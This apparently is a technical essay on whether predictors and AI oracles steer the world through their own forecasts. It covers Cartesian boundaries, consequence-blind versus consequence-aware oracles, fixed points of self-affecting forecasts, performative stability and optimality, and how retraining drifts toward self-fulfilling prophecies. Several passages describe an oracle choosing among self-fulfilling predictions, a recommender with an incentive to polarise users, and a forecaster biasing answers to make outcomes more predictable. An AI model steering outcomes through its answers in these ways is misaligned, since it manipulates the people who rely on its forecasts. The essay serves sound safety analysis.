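# Searchers that do not model how their own outputs affect the world

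## What does it mean to search for an answer without modelling its effects?

Many AI systems work by search: they generate candidate answers, score each one and return the best. In most of them, the scoring criterion does not refer to what happens after the answer is returned. Such systems interest AI safety researchers because they seem to offer a way to get useful answers from a very capable machine without giving it any power to act. An *oracle* is an AI system whose only permitted action is to answer questions. A *predictor* outputs probabilities or forecasts, and an oracle may contain one. Both still affect the world, because people act on their answers. It is an open question whether a system that leaves those effects out of its calculations can still steer events, and whether it would keep leaving them out as training made it more capable.

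A simple route planner searches for an answer without modelling its effects. It takes a map and the current traffic speeds, estimates a travel time for each candidate route and returns the quickest. If it estimates 20 minutes for the bridge and 26 for the tunnel, it returns the bridge to every driver who asks that morning. If enough of them follow the advice, the bridge takes 40 minutes. The planner misses this because it has no variable for drivers following its recommendations, though that is not exactly a bug.

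The planner finds the candidate *a* with the highest score *s*(*a*, *w*), where *w* is a state of the world that it holds fixed. If displaying *a* changes the world to *w*(*a*), a planner that accounted for its own effects would have to maximise *s*(*a*, *w*(*a*)) instead, which may have a different solution.

A chess engine is a less obvious case, because it does model the consequences of a move, looking many moves ahead and including the opponent's best replies. But it models only what happens on the board. If a player at a tournament is cheating by reading the engine's moves off a phone, no branch of the search tree represents that.

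### The boundary around the searcher

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the usual way of thinking about such systems with Alexei, a man playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in it. He treats the game as a function from button presses to pixels and looks for the presses that lead to the most reward. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like this "dualistic". Researchers also use the term *Cartesian boundary*, after Descartes's division of mind from matter, for the assumption that a system stands outside the world it models and interacts with it only through fixed inputs and outputs.

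Their other character, Emmy, lives inside the environment she is trying to change. Her mind is smaller than her world, so she can't store an exact model of it. Her choice of action is itself a fact about that world, which may also contain copies of her. Every real computer is in Emmy's position, whatever its designers assumed. An oracle's answers appear on a screen, but they can also end up in newspapers and in the inputs of other programs.

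Alexei still chooses every button press for what it does in the game. A system with a Cartesian boundary can represent only the effects that run through its official output, but it can choose outputs for the sake of those effects. The route planner leaves out more than Alexei does, since it has no model of what even its official output does.

### Three properties that people run together

Saying that an oracle "doesn't care what its answers do" can mean at least three things, each of which can be true without the other two. Its objective may not reward the effects of its answers. Its world model may not include the system itself. Or the system may model its effects but choose its output as if it had none.

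For the objective, consider a recommender that picks posts for a user and is scored on clicks. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw this as a graph with an arrow from the posts to the user's opinions, since reading changes people, and another from opinions to clicks. They prove that such a graph allows an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable (roughly, the system could change its score by controlling that variable) exactly when a path of arrows leads from the system's decision, through the variable, to the score. This graph has such a path through the user's opinions, so the recommender may have an incentive to make its user more polarised and easier to predict. The remedy is to score the recommender on the clicks that a model predicts from the user's *original* opinions. This removes the incentive because the user's present opinions no longer affect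 the score.

Nothing else about the recommender has to change. It can still have a detailed model of itself and of how its posts polarise people, and it can rank posts by every consequence that affects its score, but shifting people's opinions no longer affects that score.

The opinions may still shift. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalises the remedy. They compute the agent's return as if some "delicate" part of the world had developed as it would have under a default action, and train the agent on that return. They acknowledge that the agent may still affect the delicate part systematically, as a side effect of pursuing something else. Whether this is safe depends on how well the delicate part withstands effects the agent has no incentive to produce. They compare it to a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed in the right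 way in the right places but survives being fumbled with or even used as a mallet. They only hypothesise that political beliefs are similarly sturdy, and they consider proving such sturdiness an open problem.

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical idealisation of a reward-maximising agent, has a world model with no self in it. Demski and Garrabrant use it as the formal version of Alexei. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations, gives a program of length ℓ the weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward under that mixture. AIXI itself is not computable, so none of these programs can contain it exactly. It still chooses every action for its effects, which its objective rewards, so leaving the self out of a world model does not guarantee harmlessness. Each program also takes AIXI's actions as input. *The Self-Unaware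 AI Oracle* (Steven Byrnes, 2019) proposes a predictor that lacks this input as well.

The remaining property is that the choice of answer disregards both the searcher's self-model and its stake in the effects. A judge, for instance, knows that they are writing the ruling and how it will affect the current government, and may have strong feelings about that, but applies the law as it stands. Farquhar and colleagues mention judges as an example of a role with deliberate limits of this kind.

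It matters which property a designer relies on, because each fails in a different way. Changing the objective fails if the designer overlooked a path in the graph. Leaving the system without a model of itself fails if it can work out that it exists. Restraint like the judge's is a disposition, and it may fail if the temptation is large enough.

### Blind or aware, factual or counterfactual

In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein (2023) define terms that most of the later argument needs. An oracle is *consequence-blind* if it chooses its prediction without regard to the prediction's effects, and *consequence-aware* if it takes them into account. Separately, a *factual* oracle predicts the actual world, including the effects of its answer. A *counterfactual* oracle predicts a world that its answer does not influence, for instance one in which nobody reads it.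 The usual method is to train it only on cases in which the answer actually stayed hidden.

A counterfactual oracle is not necessarily consequence-blind. Hudson and Treutlein give the example of a person asked whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight. No answer can affect the fictional world, but the person may still pick the one their friends will like best. Similarly, an oracle could make predictions about a world in which nobody reads them, yet choose among possible predictions based on how they would affect its actual readers.

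The reverse combination, a factual but consequence-blind oracle, is also possible. It has an accurate model of the real world, including the computer it runs on, but does not recognise that this computer is making the prediction. Hudson and Treutlein are less worried by this than by an oracle that is both factual and consequence-aware, which chooses its prediction and the resulting world together. If several predictions would each come true once published, that oracle can pick whichever leaves the least uncertainty. They think a counterfactual oracle is safer than a factual one exactly to the extent that it is made consequence-blind.

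Hudson and Treutlein admit that the two distinctions blur. Suppose an oracle replaces every reference to its own predictions in its picture of the world with the output of some simpler forecaster. It could count as counterfactual, because the world it describes is slightly false, but they prefer to call it a consequence-blind oracle that makes imperfect predictions about the real world.

The counterfactual can also be in either the oracle's objective or its world model, which correspond fairly closely to the first two properties above. In the first case, the oracle has an accurate model of the real world, itself included, but its objective is to answer a question about a different world. In the second, the oracle's model of the real world is wrong because it leaves out the fact that anyone will see the answer. Hudson and Treutlein think the first is much easier to build but the second is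 preferable, since an oracle that is unaware of its own existence is consequence-blind as a result. However, it is hard to remove facts from a model robustly. They suggest that an oracle might infer its own existence from information as simple as "machines can make predictions".

Another of their examples doesn't fit neatly under either label. Suppose that publishing "80% chance of A" makes A 80% likely, and publishing "30% chance of A" makes it 30% likely. An oracle that maximises its expected score will publish 80%, because it can expect to score better when the outcome is more predictable. If the score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happens, the expected scores are about −0.50 for 80% and −0.61 for 30%. An oracle whose policy is to report its honest estimates has no preference between the two, so something else has to determine which it publishes. This second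 oracle may well use its knowledge of its own influence to work out the probabilities, but it doesn't rank its answers by their consequences.

### Searching and steering

From here on, steering means selecting outputs because of their effects. Search and steering can each occur without the other, however intensive the search. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) distinguishes two processes that are both called optimisation. His model of *selection* is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly constructs and scores candidates, then outputs a single choice. It can try any candidate it likes, and only the final output matters. His model of *control* is a heat-seeking missile, which has only one flight, and each turn it makes changes which turns it can make afterwards. A thermostat controls without searching, while a chess program uses search to control a game.

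Demski suspects that the difference is between map and territory. A search finds options that score well inside a model, while people judge a controller by what happens in the world. In the comments on his essay, one reader proposed that anything that searches internally thereby optimises something externally. Another replied that a system whose model doesn't match the world may optimise nothing in its environment, however well it searches. The reply seems right for the cases that matter here. The route planner optimises travel time on its map, and its effect on the real bridge is a by-product that the search doesn't represent.

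Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimisation in the world by how a system behaves, regardless of its internal workings. An optimising system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from a much wider set of starting points, and keeps doing so even if disturbed on the way. One of his examples is a short program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly correcting an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate halfway through, the program still arrives at 1.41421. A neural network that identifies faces in a photograph is an AI system but not an optimising system under this definition.

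Flint also compares two balls in valleys, one alone and one with a robot beside it whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. Both balls reach the bottom if nothing interferes. If a barrier is placed across the slope, the first ball stops at it, while a capable robot lifts the second one over. Flint counts both as optimising systems but considers the one with the robot more robust.

His definition deliberately covers the whole system, ball and robot together, which is a drawback here. As Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Agents*, it leaves open which part is the agent. They propose testing for goal-directed influence by asking whether a system would change its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe is very good at stopping the water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that learns that its customers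 have become more sensitive to price will probably set a different price.

The test for a predictor is to block the path by which its answers seem to bring about an outcome, then see whether the answers change to bring it about another way.

Suppose that publishing a forecast *p* gives an event probability 0.3 + 0.5*p*, so higher forecasts make the event more likely. A predictor publishes 0.6, which is correct, since 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. The public then becomes less responsive to forecasts, and the probability changes to 0.3 + 0.4*p*. A system that was steering the event towards a probability of 0.6 must raise its forecast to 0.75, because 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.6, even though the forecast of 0.75 is wrong. A predictor that only looks for a forecast that will be correct once published lowers its forecast to 0.5 and lets the event become less likely. A predictor whose model has no link from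 forecast to event stays at 0.6 until it receives new data.

To be evidence of steering, a change in the answer must restore the outcome. That outcome must be a fact about the world other than whether the answer is accurate. Otherwise every working thermometer would count as steering, because its reading changes to match the temperature. Failure to restore the outcome is only weak evidence against steering unless the system could have learned about the block and had another way to reach the outcome.

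The result of the test also depends on what is able to adapt. Kenton and colleagues consider a thermostat whose heater has been altered so that it cools the room. The thermostat does not change its behaviour, so by their definition it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the alteration, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. They say the same of most policies produced by reinforcement learning (training by reward). A policy will not adapt once its weights are frozen, but retraining in the changed environment would produce a different policy. A predictor alone could therefore fail the test for steering, even if the predictor and its training process together pass it. Anyone who runs the test has to say whether the block is only described in the predictor's input or the predictor is also retrained with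 the block in place.

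## What is a correct prediction when the prediction changes the outcome?

The event in the earlier example has probability 0.3 + 0.5*p* once someone publishes the forecast *p*. It could be a petrol shortage in a small town, where drivers who expect a shortage fill their tanks, which helps cause one. Before anyone published forecasts, the town ran short in 40% of weeks. A forecaster who relies on those records and publishes 0.4 will be wrong, because the forecast raises the probability to 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. If the forecaster then publishes 0.5, the probability becomes 0.55, and publishing 0.55 makes it 0.575.

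The *reaction function*, written *f*, gives the event's true probability *f*(*p*) once the forecast *p* is public. Here *f*(*p*) = 0.3 + 0.5*p*. A published forecast is correct if *f*(*p*) = *p*, and mathematicians call such a *p* a *fixed point* of *f*. The only solution to 0.3 + 0.5*p* = *p* is 0.6, so 0.6 is the only correct forecast that can be published in this town. A single week can't confirm it, because "correct" means that if the forecaster keeps publishing 0.6, the town runs short in 60% of weeks.

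The forecaster calculated 0.4 correctly, and the forecast would have been correct if it had been kept private. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) distinguishes private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which may. Publishing no forecast also differs from forecasting zero, which would reassure drivers and lower the probability to 0.3. The only public forecast that leaves the probability at 0.4 is 0.2, which is wrong because it doesn't match that probability.

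### When a correct forecast exists

Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would cause activity that invalidated it, according to the survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023). If the forecaster allows for the reaction, people react to the adjusted forecast, and so on without end. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *Reflexive Prediction*, say this regress gave rise to the belief that correct public prediction might be impossible.

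An endless regress can still converge. In the petrol example, each correction is half the size of the one before, so the forecasts 0.4, 0.5, 0.55 and 0.575 approach 0.6. A forecaster who knows *f* can skip the steps and solve the equation.

In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, studying prices, and Herbert Simon, studying election forecasts, showed that a solution always exists if *f* is continuous, meaning that a slight change in the forecast never makes the true probability jump. The general result follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but for a single probability the intermediate value theorem is enough. Let *g*(*p*) = *f*(*p*) − *p*, the amount by which the true probability exceeds the forecast. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so *g* can't be negative at *p* = 0 or positive at *p* = 1. If *f* is continuous, *g* must therefore equal zero at some *p* from 0 to 1, and that forecast is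 correct. In the petrol example *g* falls from 0.3 to −0.2 and reaches zero at *p* = 0.6.

The proof still holds when a higher forecast makes the event less likely. Suppose that drivers avoid a road when they hear it will be busy, so that the probability of a jam is 0.9 − 0.5*p*, where *p* is the published probability. Publishing 0.9 makes a jam only 45% likely, but publishing 0.6 makes it 60% likely. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, restates the point that in most cases where a public prediction defeats itself, at least one other prediction would have been correct.

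The theorem shows only that a correct prediction exists, and doesn't help a forecaster learn what *f* is. It also assumes that *f* is continuous. A town has a whole number of drivers, so its reaction changes in small jumps, but I don't think this matters.

If the real reaction stays within 0.01 of some continuous function, that function's fixed point is a forecast that misses by at most 0.01. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a more serious limit. In a model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

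### When no forecast is correct

Large jumps can remove the fixed point. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) describes a box with a green light and a red light. If someone feeds it the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and vice versa. A person who always does the opposite of what they hear they will do poses the same problem.

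The box is compatible with deterministic physics, and Ismael points out that anyone could write a deterministic program that behaves like it. More knowledge or faster computers wouldn't help the predictor, because the prediction has to reach the box before the box acts. A prediction could still be right if it were sealed in an envelope where the box couldn't read it.

Some contrarian boxes have a correct forecast if the forecast is a probability. Suppose the box receives a forecast *p* for green and flashes green with probability 1 − *p*. Then 0.5 is a correct forecast. But if the box flashes green whenever *p* is below 0.5 and red otherwise, no forecast is correct, because the probability of green jumps from 1 to 0 at *p* = 0.5, where the fixed point would have been.

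Institutions create such jumps whenever they act on a cut-off. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a threshold. Suppose a student has a 60% chance of graduating without help and an 80% chance with it, and the school helps anyone whose forecast is below 0.7. Any forecast below 0.7 makes the true probability 0.8, and any other forecast leaves it at 0.6, so no single forecast is correct.

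Perdomo shows that a forecaster can get around this by randomising. Here the forecaster could toss a coin to choose between 0.7 and a number just below it, say 0.699. Half of such students then get help, 70% of them graduate, and the average forecast is nearly 0.7. The forecasts are correct only in a rather weak sense, since 80% of the students with a forecast of 0.699 graduate. They pass only tests in which 0.699 and 0.7 count as almost the same number.

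The general method uses an existing type of algorithm whose forecasts stay calibrated over time even if an adversary sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. The forecaster runs the algorithm for *n* rounds, publishing forecasts and observing what happens, and saves every forecasting rule it used. For each new case, the forecaster picks one of those rules at random. Perdomo proves that the remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, however abruptly outcomes react to the forecasts. The 1954 results showed that correct forecasts exist when outcomes respond continuously to forecasts, but did not give an efficient way to find them.

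### When several forecasts are correct

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how much money arrives and how hard everyone works. Announcing 0.1 makes 0.1 true, and the same goes for 0.8 and for 0.9. Heitzig gives an explicit reaction function with this property, which simplifies to

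*f*(*p*) = *p* − (25/36)(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.8)(*p* − 0.9)(3*p* + 1).

The product is zero at exactly those three forecasts, so *f*(*p*) = *p* there. The middle one, 0.8, is unstable. Announcing 0.78 gives a probability of about 0.776, and announcing 0.82 gives about 0.823, so a forecaster who starts slightly off 0.8 and keeps revising to the resulting probability moves further away from it. Near 0.1 or 0.9, the same revisions bring the forecast closer to that value.

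An oracle that aims only to be correct has no reason to prefer one of the three, yet its answer settles whether the company probably fails or probably succeeds. Heitzig considers this a decision about the founder's world, made on grounds that her question never supplied, and worries that a capable system could learn to exploit whatever rule makes the choice. (Heitzig's remedy is to report a set of values that a fixed rule determines in advance.)

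The rule can be innocuous. Suppose the oracle looks for a fixed point by starting from 0.4, the startup's chance if the oracle gives no forecast, and repeatedly replacing the forecast with *f*(*p*). It gets about 0.31, then 0.23, and ends up at 0.1. If its programmer had chosen to start from 0.85, it would have ended up at 0.9. The procedure doesn't select an answer for its consequences, so it isn't steering, but the founder's prospects still depend on a starting number that perhaps nobody thought about.

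### Correct forecasts that are bad to receive

Even when only one forecast would be correct, making it can lead to a terrible outcome. Imagine a donor who can give a charity anything from nothing to £2 million and has already written a cheque for £1 million. Before handing it over, the donor asks the charity to predict the gift, then replaces the cheque with one for a pound less than the prediction. If the charity predicts £1,000,000, it receives £999,999. The only accurate prediction is zero, because the gift can't go any lower, and the charity then receives nothing. If the donor instead adds a pound to the prediction, up to the same maximum, the only accurate prediction is £2 million.

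The original cheque could have been for any sum without changing either result. The donor doesn't have to be very perverse either, since adding or subtracting a penny would push the accurate prediction just as far. A charity that insisted on perfect accuracy would give up almost a million pounds to remove an error of one pound.

This doesn't depend on a strange donor. Suppose that *f*(*p*) = *a* + 0.99*p*, so the outcome follows the forecast almost exactly. The correct forecast is the fixed point, 100*a*, which is 0.2 if *a* is 0.002 and 0.8 if *a* is 0.008. These two reactions differ by only 0.006 at every forecast, so it would take a great deal of data to tell them apart. In the petrol example, where the slope is 0.5, the same difference would move the correct forecast by only 0.012.

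Real outcomes seldom follow forecasts so closely. A donor has a budget and reasons for giving, and if people react only weakly to a forecast, the correct public forecast is close to what would have happened anyway. The worrying exception is a forecast that gives people a new idea of what to do. If a trusted oracle tells the owner of a profitable firm to expect no profit next year, the owner may conclude that disaster is coming and close the firm. The forecast would then be correct, even though the firm might have done well without it.

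### Stable and optimal predictions

Machine learning mostly ignored this until *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), a paper that gave its name to the field and to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's later survey. A *performative prediction* is one whose publication changes the probability of what it predicts. The paper considers a model with adjustable parameters θ. Deploying the model changes the people it makes predictions about, so the data it then receives come from a distribution D(θ) that depends on θ. Let *L*(θ′, θ) be the expected loss of a model θ′ on data from D(θ).

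A model θ is *performatively stable* if no alternative θ′ has a lower loss *L*(θ′, θ) on the data θ produces. It is *performatively optimal* if *L*(θ, θ) is as low as possible, with each candidate evaluated on the data it would produce.

For a single published probability the difference is easy to calculate. If an event has probability *r*, a forecast *q* has an expected squared error of (*q* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*). The first term measures how wrong the forecast is. The second is the event's own unpredictability, which no forecast can remove while *r* stays fixed. To check whether a published *p* is stable, hold *r* at *f*(*p*) and look for the best *q*. That is *q* = *f*(*p*), so *p* is stable exactly when it is a fixed point. To find the optimal forecast, minimise

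(*p* − *f*(*p*))² + *f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*)).

When a forecast affects an event, it can also affect how predictable the event is. A slightly wrong forecast may score better than a correct one if publishing it makes the event easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the coin lands heads with probability 0.5 + 0.2*p* after someone publishes the forecast *p*. The stable forecast is 0.625, because the coin then lands heads 62.5% of the time. The optimal forecast, which minimises expected squared error, is about 0.667, although the coin then lands heads only about 63.3% of the time. The expected squared error is about 0.2344 for the stable forecast and 0.2333 for the optimal one. The difference is tiny, but a system that minimised its expected loss and accounted for its own influence would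 still publish 0.667, despite having calculated that the probability of heads would be about 0.633.

An optimal forecast may also exist where no stable one does. For the box that flashes green when the forecast is below 0.5 and red otherwise, the optimal forecast is 0.5. It is never correct, but its squared error of 0.25 is lower than that of any other forecast.

Stability can be a weaker condition than correctness. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note, the 1954 work assumed that a perfect private prediction was possible, while a machine-learning model may be too simple to fit the data even if nobody reacts to it. Stability then means only that no other model of the same type would do better on the data at hand. They compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data that a stable model produces never give a reason to replace it. In the petrol town, the forecaster publishes 0.6 and sees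 shortages in 60% of weeks. Those records don't show that shortages occurred in only 40% of weeks before the forecasts began.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together if the data react only weakly to the model and the loss function is strongly convex in θ and not too sensitive to changes in the data. Without such conditions, they can be very far apart. In an example from Perdomo's 2025 paper, publishing a forecast *p* makes an event's probability *p* + 0.01 if *p* is at most 0.5, and *p* − 0.01 if it is higher. No single forecast is correct, but a random mixture of 0.5 and a number just above it can be calibrated to any desired precision. Its expected squared error is about 0.25, almost the worst possible here. Publishing 0 makes the event 1% likely and gives an expected squared error of 0.01, as does publishing 1, which makes the event 99% likely. The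 calibrated forecaster therefore leaves the event about 50% likely. A forecaster willing to be off by one percentage point could tell people almost exactly what will happen, but would also largely decide it.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways a model can reduce its loss. It can learn the patterns in current data, or it can "steer" the data towards a distribution that is easier to predict. They call any such shift steering, whether or not the system chose its output to cause it. The basic theory assumes that deploying the same model twice has the same effect both times. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a synthesis of the field, cites extensions to worlds that change state between deployments and to several predictors that influence the same data.

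### Questions whose answers do not react

The problem disappears if *f* is constant, so that *f*(*p*) = *c* for every forecast *p*. Then *c* is both the only fixed point and the correct private prediction. It is also the optimal forecast, because the event's unpredictability, *c*(1 − *c*), does not depend on the published forecast. Perdomo and colleagues observe that the stable, optimal and ordinary supervised-learning solutions are the same in this case.

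Mathematics gives the clearest examples. A statement about prime numbers is true or false regardless of an oracle's answer, so *c* is 1 or 0. But small changes to the question can bring the problem back. Whether anyone will publish a proof of the statement by next year may well depend on the forecast, since mathematicians are more likely to work on a problem if a trusted oracle predicts that they will solve it. And a constant *f* means only that the answer can't affect its own truth. If the statement implies that a widely used cipher is easy to break, an oracle that confirms it may still cause a lot of trouble.

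## Does a predictor that ignores its influence still steer the outcome?

When the forecaster in the petrol town publishes 0.4 based on old records, the chance of a shortage rises from 0.4 to 0.5. Any predictor with readers may influence the outcome like this. If the forecaster then stops publishing, the influence goes no further. A single forecast can still do a lot of damage, but the forecaster got 0.4 by counting past shortages and would have published it whatever its effect on the drivers.

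Forecasters usually check their results and correct the model, though. Suppose this one publishes the same number every week for a year, counts the shortages, and uses that year's share as the forecast for the following year. The forecasts then follow the familiar sequence of 0.4, 0.5, 0.55, 0.575 and so on towards 0.6. The forecaster never learns that *f* exists and may assume that its forecasts don't affect shortages. The records look just like those of a town whose petrol supply is slowly getting worse.

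### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues call this procedure repeated risk minimisation. After each deployment, the developer fits the model that would have had the lowest loss on the data gathered under the previous one. They prove that the models converge to a single stable one if

ρ = *εβ*/*γ* < 1.

*ε* limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by a given amount. *β* limits how much the gradient of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change, and *γ* is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves. For a single published probability scored by squared error, *β* and *γ* are both 2 and cancel, and *ε* is the largest absolute slope of *f*, so the condition requires that slope to be less than 1. In the petrol town the slope is 0.5, so each retraining halves the forecast's distance to the fixed point. That distance is 0.2 for the first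 forecast and about 0.0002 after ten retrainings.

Without the condition, retraining may never settle. One example is the box that flashes green with probability 1 − *p*, where the slope is −1. A forecaster who starts at 0.4 sees green 60% of the time, publishes 0.6, sees green 40% of the time, and goes back to 0.4. The forecasts alternate for ever, although 0.5 would have been correct. Retraining also never settles at the school that helps students with forecasts below 0.7. Students with a forecast of 0.6 get help, which raises their graduation rate to 80%. The retrained model therefore forecasts 0.8 for similar students the next year, who get no help and graduate at 60%. The forecast then returns to 0.6, so students of this kind get help every other year.

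In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo call the usual restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice", because doctors and schools act on cut-offs and outcomes jump at those cut-offs. Convergence in a looser sense needs much weaker assumptions, as they show in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026). Their result covers any "no-regret" learner, meaning one whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. Gradient descent qualifies under fairly mild conditions. However outcomes react, the models that such a learner deploys form a stable mixture, in which no single alternative would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the same data.

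In the school example, if a forecaster predicts the average graduation rate of all past years, the forecasts approach 0.7. They keep switching from one side of the cut-off to the other, and the result is much the same as tossing a coin.

Regret compares a learner with alternative models on the same data, so it leaves out the outcomes those models would have produced. A learner could therefore have no regret and still be far from the best result available to it.

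The drift can also be quick. Farina and Perdomo suggest that a large social media platform might deploy a new model a few dozen times a year. At that rate, a forecast that behaved like the one in the petrol town would come within 0.01 of its fixed point in about two months.

### Why learning stops at the stable forecast

Developers train most machine-learning models by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. Suppose the current forecast is *p*, so that the records show shortages in a share *f*(*p*) of weeks. The gradient step depends on how the expected squared error on those records, (*q* − *f*(*p*))² + *f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*)), changes with the candidate forecast *q*. It holds *f*(*p*) fixed, which is reasonable because changing the model can't alter past weeks. At *q* = *p* the slope is 2(*p* − *f*(*p*)), which is zero exactly when *p* is a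 fixed point, so learning stops there.

But a different forecast would have produced different weeks. Writing *f*′ for the slope of *f*, the true expected error changes with the published forecast at the rate

2(*p* − *f*(*p*))(1 − *f*′(*p*)) + *f*′(*p*)(1 − 2*f*(*p*)).

At 0.6 the first part is zero, and the second is 0.5 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.1. A slightly higher forecast would score better, because it would push the shortage rate further above 50% and make shortages easier to predict. The gradient step omits the second part, so the forecaster stays at 0.6.

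Finding the missing term requires comparing weeks that followed different forecasts. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), data from a single model can show that the model is stable but not that it is optimal. *When Predictions Shape Reality* lists several methods that estimate the full slope, under the name performative gradient descent. Ordinary retraining isn't one of them, but a training process that tries varied forecasts and keeps whichever scored best may account for the missing term without anyone intending it.

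An ordinary retrained predictor can even move to a forecast that is bad by its own standard. Suppose it forecasts a number instead of a probability, and two forecasts would be correct on average. After a forecast of −2 the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, and after a forecast of 4 they have a standard deviation of 4, so the expected squared errors are 1 and 16. If the reaction function has a slope of 2 near −2 and −0.8 near 4, retraining moves the forecast away from −2 and towards 4, even if it starts close to −2. The slope of the reaction function, not the score, determines which correct forecast the predictor can settle at.

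### A learner that ends up predicting only one thing

So far the predictor has published a probability. Nobody can list a probability for every possible version of a speech or a film, so it is more practical to output one version drawn at random from the predictor's distribution, which changes how the feedback works.

A model with only two outcomes, A and B, is enough to show how a predictor that ignores its influence can still steer the outcome. When the predictor announces A, A happens 99% of the time and B happens otherwise. When it announces B, B always happens. The predictor is a Bayesian learner that assumes the rounds are independent and that A has the same unknown probability in each. It announces A with a probability equal to its current estimate of that probability, and none of its hypotheses include announcements.

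If the predictor announces A with probability *q*, then A happens with probability 0.99*q*. The two probabilities are equal only when *q* = 0. So a learner whose prior gave some weight to every range of possible values ends up always announcing B, and from then on it is always right. The hypothesis that B happens in every round fits the recent data perfectly, but it is false as a claim about the world, because announcing A would almost certainly have led to A.

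How long this takes depends on what the learner does with old data. Suppose it keeps everything. After *n* rounds in which A has happened *S* times, its estimate is about *S*/*n*, so the next round adds 0.99*S*/*n* to the count on average. The count then grows in proportion to *n*<sup>0.99</sup>, and the share of A falls in proportion to *n*<sup>−0.01</sup>. That is extraordinarily slow. If the share is 50% after a thousand rounds, it will be about 44% after a billion. To halve it, the number of rounds must grow by a factor of 2<sup>100</sup>, roughly a million million million million million. (These are averages. Luck in the early rounds has a large and lasting effect on the share in any one run.)

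Now suppose that each round of training uses a large amount of data, all gathered under the latest version of the predictor. The share of A then shrinks by 1% each round, so it halves in about 69 rounds (0.99<sup>69</sup> ≈ 0.5). A share that began at 50% falls to about 0.3% after 500 rounds.

Both learners have the same limit, but only the second will get close to it. A proof that a predictor converges to a self-fulfilling prophecy may therefore be of very little use to an engineer until someone works out how fast it converges. *Who's afraid of synthetic data?* (2026), a review of simulated patients in medicine, reports a similar contrast for generative models that learn from their own outputs. The models reliably collapse, losing rare cases and minority patterns, when developers repeatedly replace real data with synthetic data, but performance can remain stable if developers keep the real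 data and add synthetic data to it. The parallel is loose, since those models learn from what they generated and the learner above learns from events that its announcements helped to cause.

### Does anything push back?

A process that ends up in the same place from many starting points looks purposeful. If someone tampers with the petrol forecast and publishes 0.9, retraining brings it down to 0.75, then 0.675, and eventually back to 0.6. By Flint's definition, the forecaster and the town together form an optimising system.

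But the test for steering is whether the answers change to restore the outcome after a disturbance. Suppose a second filling station opens and *f* becomes 0.1 + 0.5*p*. The published forecast of 0.6 now makes a shortage only 40% likely. A system steering towards a 60% chance of shortage could still get it by publishing 1, since 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6. The retrained forecaster instead publishes 0.4, then 0.3, then 0.25, approaching the new fixed point of 0.2. Shortages become rarer, and nothing in the system acts to restore the 60% chance.

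The forecaster was free to retrain throughout, so this result counts against steering by the predictor and its training process together. The two-outcome learner behaves the same way. If A starts to follow its announcement every time, while B follows its own 99% of the time, a learner that uses fresh data drifts towards A unless it has already stopped announcing A altogether.

*Drift to an attractor* seems the right name for this. The attractor is a value that the forecasts return to after someone disturbs them, and it moves whenever the reaction function changes. Similarly, a ball left alone in a valley rolls to the bottom, and if the landscape shifts, it rolls to the new bottom.

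A consequence-blind predictor therefore does not steer merely because its developers keep retraining it, provided the updates treat recorded outcomes as given. Drift can still take a town from shortages in 40% of weeks to shortages in 60% of them, and drivers then queue just as long as they would if somebody had planned it. But because the drift does not come from a preference about petrol inside the predictor, an investigator who wants to know where the forecast will end up has to study how people react to it and which data the developers keep.

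### A user who follows the forecasts

The answer is less clear if the person who receives the forecast is trying to match it. Someone might ask a predictor every morning how they will spend the evening, and often do what it describes if they can see how. Without a forecast, they would go running on 40% of evenings and stay in on the rest. When the predictor predicts a run, they go on 90% of evenings. When it predicts an evening in, they stay in on 99% of them, because that is easier.

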